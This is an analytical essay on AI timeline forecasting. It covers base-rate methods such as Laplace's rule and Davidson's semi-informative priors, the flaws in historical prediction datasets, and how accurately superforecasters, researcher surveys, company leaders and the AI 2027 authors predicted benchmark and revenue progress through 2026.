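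Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. After about 1973, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. A handful of pioneers believed for about 15 years that human-level AI was imminent, and they were badly wrong, but it is misleading to say that experts have always believed this.

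### A collection of 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 statements about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which they reduced to a single year for each prediction. The most common predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. They also tested the idea that people expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

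Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding rested on two comparisons that turned out to be faulty. They found that expert predictions looked just like non-expert predictions, and like 15 predictions that had already failed.

*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by occupation, people working specifically on AGI placed it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of cases, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

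AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a selection effect in the comparison with failed predictions. By 2012, a prediction made in 1995 could have failed only if it named a date less than 17 years ahead. Failed predictions therefore look less far ahead than typical predictions from the same period. If they nevertheless resemble the whole collection, later forecasters must have been making different predictions from earlier ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

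AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the collection that has only 65 predictions after the removal of duplicates and biased entries. The six from before 1980 were all unusually optimistic. People who volunteered predictions gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, and the median date predicted by AGI researchers since 2000 was 18 years earlier than the median for other AI researchers. Someone who expects AGI soon is more likely to work on it and to talk about it, so the most prominent forecasts are probably too early on average. This is a good reason to discount today's public forecasts.

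The sample is also small and narrow. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an estimate that people had made about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the cleaned collection comes from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

Forecasters also tend to say that AGI is "about 20 years" away. A reasonable person could give that answer every year, since someone who thinks AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always put the median about 20 years away. The repeated answer can still look like evasion, because 20 years is soon enough to be interesting and late enough to avoid embarrassment. But recent forecasts don't follow this pattern. Sarma and colleagues found that in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing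 power, the predicted dates have moved closer instead of receding by a year each year.

The failure of every prediction whose date has passed is also weak evidence against short timelines, because any date given for an invention that doesn't exist yet is either wrong or still in the future. Every expired prediction of powered flight had also failed by 1902, a year before the Wright brothers flew.

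### Seventy years without AGI

Another approach counts the years in which nobody built AGI, instead of looking at what people predicted. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to do this when he asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

Suppose AGI has the same chance, p, of arriving each year, and that at the start we know nothing about p, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n years without AGI is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, this is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m years without AGI is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that, after n years without AGI, another m will pass without it:

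(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The chance that AGI arrives during those m years is whatever remains:

m / (n + m + 1)

Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so n is 70 at the end of 2026. The chance of AGI in the next four years is then 4/75, or about 5%. For the next five years, to the end of 2031, it is 5/76, or 6.6%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that this rule is far too optimistic at the start. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within one year and a 91% chance within ten, which is more optimistic than even Simon was. The early results also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. If we count months instead of years, the chance for the first decade rises to 99%. After 70 years the unit hardly matters, but the initial optimism still makes today's figure too high.

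### Starting with a more realistic guess

Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible probability for the first year and then reduce it as the failures accumulate. If the first-year chance is 1/N, the chance of AGI in the next m years after n failures is:

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. To choose N, Davidson looked at several reference classes. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson listed 11 great scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out projects that failed. Another was the rare inventions that transform work and society. Davidson also used AI Impacts' finding that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. The last column of the table applies the formula to the five years after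 2026.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 6.6% |
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, optimistic | 1/50 | 4.0% |
| Inventions that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 2.5% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 2.0% |
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, conservative | 1/300 | 1.3% |

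Davidson considers all these arguments weak and prefers a value of about 1/300. With that value, 70 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. So the long wait for AGI is not strong evidence that it remains far away. Someone who uses this method and gets a much lower probability must have thought from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson shows that a forecast that starts too optimistic can later become too pessimistic. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds in 1956. AGI is impossible in 200 of them, and the other 800 follow Laplace's rule, which sets the first-year chance of AGI at 1/2. After 70 years without AGI, only about 11 of those 800 worlds are left (800/71), so AGI is almost certainly impossible, and the chance of seeing it by 2031 is about 0.35%. If the first-year chance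 in the 800 worlds is 1/100 instead, 469 of them are left, and the chance of AGI by 2031 is about 2%, nearly six times as high.

### Counting research and computing power

Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so it may be wrong to count every year equally. Another version of the model counts each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as one trial. Davidson estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, so a year of AI research counts as about two and a half years of growth at the general rate. This increases the number of past failures and the number of attempts in the next few years by the same factor. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2031 doubles from 1.3% to about 2.6%.

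Davidson also counted increases in the computing power used for the largest training run. One version assumes that AGI had no chance of arriving until a run used about 10^21 operations, roughly what it might take to imitate a human brain for two weeks. It then gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 10^41 operations, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the history of evolution. Those figures are 20 factors of ten apart, so after n factors of ten without AGI, the chance that it arrives during the next m is:

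m / (20 + n + m)

GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020. If the largest run has grown fourfold each year since then, it now uses about 10^27, six factors of ten above the starting point. If that growth continues, it will gain another three by the end of 2031, and the chance of AGI in that time would be 3/29, or about 10%. The biological estimates are very speculative, as Davidson says. In 2021 this version gave AGI an 18% chance of arriving by 2036, while Davidson's three other ways of using computing power gave 11%, 12% and 22%.

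In 2021, Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% when attempts were counted in years, 8% when counted in research and 15% when counted in computing power. The overall estimate was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. The last two central estimates are higher because research and computing power were growing unusually fast, so counting by either one puts many more attempts in the next few years. One of Davidson's two assumptions about spending was that the most expensive training run before 2036 would cost $100 million. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more.

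One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the model, called the approach useless, saying that there is no "first trial" at building AGI. Davidson accepts that research is not really a series of lottery draws, but argues that the results depend mainly on the inputs. For example, if AGI requires 100 independent achievements rather than one, and the chance of success in the first century stays the same, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 6.9%, because success becomes less likely in the early decades and more likely later.

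A more important limitation is that the model deliberately ignores how capable AI already is. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Given what systems can do in late 2026, the omission probably now makes those probabilities too low.

### Forecasts of other technologies

If forecasters generally expect technology to arrive too early, we could correct AI timelines by their usual error. But Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, found it hard to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more. Many were too vague to score, and the facts needed to check the others were often hard to find. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. There was also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a high score might mean only that the questions were easy.

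The record therefore doesn't reliably show how much to adjust predictions about AI. Evidence specific to AI is weak too. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an earlier analysis of 64 questions about AI, which found only inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) uses a different reference class, technologies that improve gradually when people invest heavily in them. Cars became faster steadily, and the essay predicts that AI will improve in the same way. It estimates at most a 1–2% chance of AGI within ten years at the 2018 pace of progress. It also argues that ignorance alone can't justify giving AGI a 10% chance, because the same ignorance would justify 10% for advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe and a collapse of the financial system. With ten such possibilities, all independent,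 at least one would happen in 65% of decades (1 − 0.9^10), which seems too often.

This is a good argument against choosing 10% without evidence, but it doesn't apply to people who reach 10% or more from evidence about AI. The essay's ten-year forecast runs until late 2028, so it may still prove right. However, the essay said that if timelines were short, we should see "ground-breaking progress all the time", and it cited the lack of such progress since 2016 as evidence against them. By that test, AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 supports short timelines.

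### Predictions of the end of the world

Some sceptics compare short timelines to the long series of failed predictions that the world was about to end. If there have been 1,000 such predictions and all failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%. There is no agreed count, but any plausible count gives a tiny probability.

Predictions of imminent AI resemble other predictions that everything is about to change. In both cases, a community may form around the belief, and some people may be drawn to it for psychological reasons. Someone who knows only that a prediction is dramatic and imminent should give it a very low probability.

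But nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record would contain only failures however dangerous the world was. AGI is also a technology, and someone can expect it by 2031 without expecting disaster. The usual reply, that prophets relied on scripture whereas AI forecasters rely on data, is true of the archbishop in 1014 but not of everyone in the class. The people who predicted a population catastrophe in the 20th century had real figures for population growth but were wrong about what would follow. The class is therefore most relevant to the step from more capable AI to a transformed world, and has little bearing on whether a company will build an AI that is better than its researchers.

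### How often have declared limits fallen?

People who expect AGI soon have their own favourite reference class, the tasks that AI supposedly could not do and then did, such as chess, Go, essay writing and now famous mathematical proofs. But people remember a supposed limit mostly when AI overcomes it, so this list overstates how often AI overcomes such limits.

A fairer test uses a list of predictions written in advance. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the predicted dates of AI milestones with the dates AI reached them. AI could write Python code for standard sorting algorithms in 2021, five years before the predicted date. It gave good answers to open-ended questions in 2022, four years early. But when the comparison came out, AI still could not beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which was predicted for 2020, or fold laundry as well as the best people, which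 was predicted for 2021. In late 2026, Erdil was still forecasting that robots would fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

So the errors went in both directions. AI tended to succeed at language and programming tasks earlier than predicted and at physical tasks later. These delays matter less for definitions of AGI that leave out physical work, such as LEAP's.

Passing a supposed limit has also often meant less than people expected. Some early researchers believed that playing great chess required the essence of human thought, so a program that mastered it would reveal the principles of all intelligence. Computers then became superhuman at chess without becoming much better at anything else. A high rate of passing such limits is good evidence that AI will pass the next one, but weaker evidence that it will soon pass all of them, as AGI requires.

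### From a base rate to a forecast

The calculations above, based on years, research and computing power, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 at about 1% to 10%. Davidson's lowest preferred value, a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, gives 0.5%. Someone could honestly start anywhere in that range, and the choice would make a real difference to their final estimate.

The next step is to update on the specific evidence, using its likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that AI as capable as today's, and improving as fast, had an 80% chance of existing by late 2026 if AGI arrives by 2031, but an 8% chance if it doesn't. The ratio is then 10, and someone who started with a 5% chance of AGI by 2031 should move to 34%.

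| Starting probability | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 99 |
| 5% | 34% | 19 |
| 10% | 53% | 9 |

People who agree about the evidence can end up at 9% or 53% because they chose different reference classes. Someone who starts at 10% needs fairly strong evidence to conclude that timelines are short, and someone who starts at 1% needs much stronger evidence.

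A ratio of 10 seems defensible, since few people who expected AGI to take decades also expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2026. A ratio of 100 is much harder to defend, because it implies that a world like today's would almost always reach AGI within five years. Yet Erdil's forecast describes a plausible world in which rapid progress continues and full automation still takes until about 2040.

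Time horizons, benchmark scores and mathematical proofs all reflect the same improvement in the same models, so they should share one ratio. Someone who starts from the 10% figure has already counted the growth in computing power and can't treat it as new evidence.

A base rate can also stop applying when the process behind it changes. By Davidson's figure of 1 in 170, any given famous conjecture had about a 0.6% chance of being settled in 2026. Armstrong and Sotala reasoned similarly in 2012 when they suggested that the age of the Riemann hypothesis was a hint that nobody was about to solve it. This reasoning was sensible while only people worked on such problems. By 2026, AI's measured progress in mathematics was a much better guide than the history of human attempts.

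### Did earlier forecasters have a trend to extrapolate?

People with short timelines often say that the failed forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s are irrelevant because those forecasters had no measurements of AI's abilities. This is largely true. Simon and Newell mentioned the speed of research but gave no figures for it in the passages usually quoted. Good introduced his guess, the year 1978, with the words "For what it is worth".

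Some later forecasters did base their predictions on a trend. The cleaned collection contains only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three projected when growing computing power would let machines match an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Computing power kept growing quickly, but Armstrong and Sotala point out that such arguments work only if AI needs no new ideas, which forecasters often failed to show.

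METR's trend is better evidence because it measures what AI can do rather than how much computing power it has. But it still relies on a similar assumption, that success on the measured tasks will carry over to everything else that experts do. AI researchers have made this mistake before. A 1982 *Fortune* article quoted by Muehlhauser called it the "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine. When researchers tried to go further, the number of possibilities their programs had to consider became unmanageable.

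Base rates would have been little help in 1957, when the field was a year old. The best criticism came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who studied the programs and argued in 1965 that their methods would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser expected the critique to be poor, but concluded that Dreyfus was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Sceptics today likewise have a stronger case when they identify something that current methods can't do than when they point out that other people once made similar predictions.

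The early forecasts also began to fail quickly. By 1967 all four of Simon and Newell's deadlines had passed, and the field was clearly far behind schedule. By 2026, by contrast, AI had reached several milestones in language, programming and mathematics earlier than most forecasters expected. This difference between the two periods should count for more than the similarity of their predictions.

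## Who has forecast recent AI progress best?

Since 2022, people who expected AI to improve quickly have usually forecast its abilities better than people who expected slow progress, and even many of the optimists guessed too low. The main exceptions are the leaders of AI companies, who have named dates that passed without the promised event. Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI itself.

### The 2022 tournament

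The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

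Four of the answers concerned what AI could do. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was the date AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

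| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave every one of these results a probability below 50%, and the superforecasters' was lower each time. Each result was between two and four times as probable on the experts' numbers as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that would be the right figure only if the results were independent. All four depended on the same improvement in language models, so the fair figure is much smaller, perhaps not far above the ratio for a single result.

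The experts may have done better on AI partly because they were more optimistic about technology in general. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

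Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The no-change rule did well because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. This supports the saying that "nothing ever happens", but the same rule would have been badly wrong on the AI questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

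AI may be harder to forecast than most subjects. Asterisk describes an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts scored better than Laplace's rule on both sets, but the improvement was about 30% smaller on the AI questions. That could also be because Metaculus asked harder questions about AI.

### Surveys of AI researchers

People who build AI have not been much better at forecasting it. In the summer of 2022, AI researchers in Grace's survey forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. When Asterisk graded the answers the following year, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median researcher expected. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% confidence intervals.

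AI had already reached some of the milestones when the researchers answered. It had beaten top poker players in 2019, for example, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. The wording of the survey could explain that error, since people may assume that nobody would ask about something that has already happened. But ChatGPT reached five other milestones about three months after the survey, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected AI to master the tasks was also only weakly correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

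The same survey had done well in 2016, with as many milestones arriving later than predicted as earlier. Asterisk suggests that respondents in both years mostly gave a time that sounded reasonable, such as five years for something moderately hard. That happened to be about right in 2016, but by 2022 moderately hard milestones were months away.

The survey's largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 it asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports a median of about 2054. AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, 21 months later, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. This does not strictly refute the forecast, because a median leaves half the probability for earlier dates, but few people with a median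 of 2054 would have put much weight on 2026.

Todd had not expected it either, and had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

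### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

LEAP's panel has made the same kind of mistake over shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes forecasts for the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, from a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

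That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them. Even so, it took models at most a few weeks to reach the score the experts had forecast for five years ahead. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps using a different set of problems.

In its spring 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how long METR's longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast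 and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

The panel's answers look like an extension of the older trend. The median expert expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which is about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. At the faster rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 7.5 hours by December.

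The experts seem to have expected progress almost to stall after 2026. Their median forecast for the 80% horizon was 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. That is about 1.2 doublings, or roughly three years per doubling. The comparison is rough because the two medians may come from different people. Superforecasters, who have usually expected less from AI than experts have, gave 2028 for the eight-hour milestone.

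Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, did better on this measure. He predicted a horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he thought the forecast was on track. But he badly underestimated AI's progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He expected AI to solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

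Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a rise from 2% to 4% suggests a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Todd follows AI for a living, but he still made this mistake, which is a version of exponential growth bias.

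Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies is the only one of his forecasts that he thinks may have been too optimistic.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that only company leaders tended to overestimate it. He takes short timelines seriously, so this conclusion fits his own view. But anyone can check the benchmark scores, and he lists his own errors at length.

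The best group result comes from Dean and Lifland's survey, which the AI Digest, a site about AI progress, ran around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of the survey's 421 respondents with what happened.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
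| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

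The respondents expected very large gains on all five benchmarks in one year and were close to right about most of them. On FrontierMath, they forecast a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd later forecast for the end of 2026. Many of them had the advantage of knowing that OpenAI's o3 model, announced around the time the survey opened, had already reached 24%.

They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Their revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date and partly because many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew about 4.8-fold. They also expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did.

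### Company leaders

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a public list of famous predictions. On 4 September 2026, five of its 11 entries had a final verdict. One had come true: Yudkowsky's prediction, in a bet with Christiano, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The four that had failed were Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, a prediction by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Amodei's prediction that AI would soon be writing 90% of code, and a 2016 prediction about radiologists by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

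These predictions did fail, and three of them came from people who run AI companies. But one success in five is very weak evidence about company leaders in general. Even if the five were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. And the sample isn't random, because the site picks what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which are probably less careful than most.

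The verdicts also depend on how the site turns a remark into a test. Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training new radiologists. The site's test was whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. It had not, and the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton's advice was clearly bad, but the number of radiologists does not directly measure whether deep learning is better at their job.

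Counting hits also ignores how confident forecasters were. Someone who gave each of five events a 20% chance and saw one happen would be perfectly calibrated. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts for 2018 to 2025. That is a much better rate than the ledger's, but without probabilities we can't tell whether it reflects skill or easier questions.

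Todd instead judges company leaders by how late they were. He thinks someone who took what they predicted within six months and allowed six to 18 months would have done well. As a general rule, that means multiplying their predicted times by one to three. 80,000 Hours (2026), an organisation that gives career advice and makes a podcast about AI, recalls Amodei saying in early 2025 that his "country of geniuses" was quite likely within two or three years. Multiplying that by one to three gives two to nine years, or 2027 to 2034. A rule based on short forecasts may not work for long ones, and the range includes both short and fairly long timelines.

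Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 will soon provide another test. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, expects the prediction to have proved clearly false by the middle of that year, though it notes that Anthropic never made clear how likely it thought this was. Redwood itself expected that in early 2027 AI would perhaps double the speed of research engineering inside the leading AI companies, and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day.

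By October 2026, METR's study suggested that Anthropic's staff were already getting a larger boost than that, although Tadepalli's much lower estimate does not support this. OpenAI's agents were completing 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours. So Redwood may turn out to be right that Anthropic's date was too early, and its own forecast may not be far off in either direction.

### The authors of *AI 2027*

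*AI 2027*'s two best-known authors have changed their AGI forecasts many times. The AI Futures Project has published a history of the dates by which each thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Some early entries were reconstructed from forecasts of slightly different events.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
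| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In the roughly three years from December 2022 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about three and a half years later, so by his own estimate AGI was no closer at the end than at the beginning. This fits the complaint that AI forecasts keep getting pushed back, though only for those three years. Lifland's forecasts moved the other way. Every change from 2021 to April 2025 brought his date for AGI closer, by 29 years in all. A run of changes in one direction suggests that a forecaster is reacting too slowly.

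Kokotajlo and Lifland both lengthened their timelines during 2025. Kokotajlo was convinced by an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, while Lifland corrected errors in the group's model and took account of METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because it predicted less help from AI in reaching that point.

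Many others also lengthened their timelines. According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. They had sensible reasons. Training on problems with checkable answers had not made models much better at messy tasks such as booking a flight. More than two thirds of the gain from reasoning models seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and there weren't enough chips to keep increasing thinking time. Analysts therefore expected progress to slow in 2026, but it sped up.

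The podcast episode behind this account had already given the best reason to doubt it. When an old method stopped yielding much, companies repeatedly found something new to scale up. People who lengthened their timelines could explain exactly why the trend should slow, but their forecasts for the next year would have been more accurate if they had assumed it would continue.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's date for automated coding more than a year earlier and Lifland's by a similar amount. The dates got slightly earlier again in August and much earlier in November. It is too soon to know which revisions were improvements. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the late dates of January 2026 will look mistaken; if not, November's early dates will.

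The scenario itself is easier to score because its predictions include numbers and dates. In February 2026 its authors graded its predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's speed. That figure is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, which the authors consider less important.

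The predictions behind that single figure varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The time-horizon prediction has two curves because the original graph contained an error, and it was on schedule by one curve and a third too fast by the other. The scenario also put one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

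By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They said their biggest error was about public awareness of AI, which had not increased in the survey they used to measure it. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and they saw no sign of this. Todd adds that the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

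*Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from autumn 2025 by someone outside the project, was more favorable than the authors' own assessment and found the scenario's mid-2025 predictions only about a month late. In August 2026 the authors found that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted for that point, but in November they concluded that the speedup was ahead of schedule. Their grade changed because METR's estimate did, so the grade on the scenario's most important prediction depends on the same redacted study as the group's latest dates.

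Even so, few other long, specific forecasts have been this accurate. The record of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, is less clear. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight main predictions as on track and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are still unsettled.

### Does accuracy about benchmarks carry over to AGI?

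So far, people who forecast benchmarks well have not had similar views about when AGI will arrive, so we can't use their accuracy to choose a date. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected this later. The second group did slightly better, but Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant.

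People can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who disagree in large part over how much a higher score brings AI closer to doing real jobs. Even a perfect record of forecasting FrontierMath scores would not settle that question.

The results of the 2022 tournament were similar for risk. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared their views on catastrophes before 2100. The correlations between accuracy and worry were all close to zero. But only four of the 38 questions measured AI progress in this way, so the test could easily have missed a link between being right about AI and expecting more from it.

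A better test comes in 2030. The tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, it will count heavily against the superforecasters, but if he doesn't, it will be only weak evidence about which group forecasts better, since both thought it unlikely.

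Luck also makes individual records hard to interpret. If 1,000 people each answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right, and some of them might become known as good forecasters. Schmidt's forecast about mathematics was impressive, but one success is weak evidence about his other predictions. Cotra's record is stronger because it covers many questions. Cotra came third of the 421 respondents for 2025, but still set the forecasts for 2026 too low.

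Superforecasters and surveyed researchers have underestimated AI's progress on measurable tasks several times in a row, so their AGI dates are probably somewhat too late. How much too late is unclear, because they may have underestimated progress on benchmarks but been roughly right about how much benchmarks matter.

### Insiders and enthusiasts

People inside AI companies see models months before anyone else and know which experiments have worked. They also have an incentive to seem close to AGI, because that attracts investors and staff. The record suggests that both the access and the incentive affect their forecasts. Company leaders have predicted advances too early, which fits that incentive, but Todd thinks they were closer to the truth than most of the outsiders who dismissed them as salesmen.

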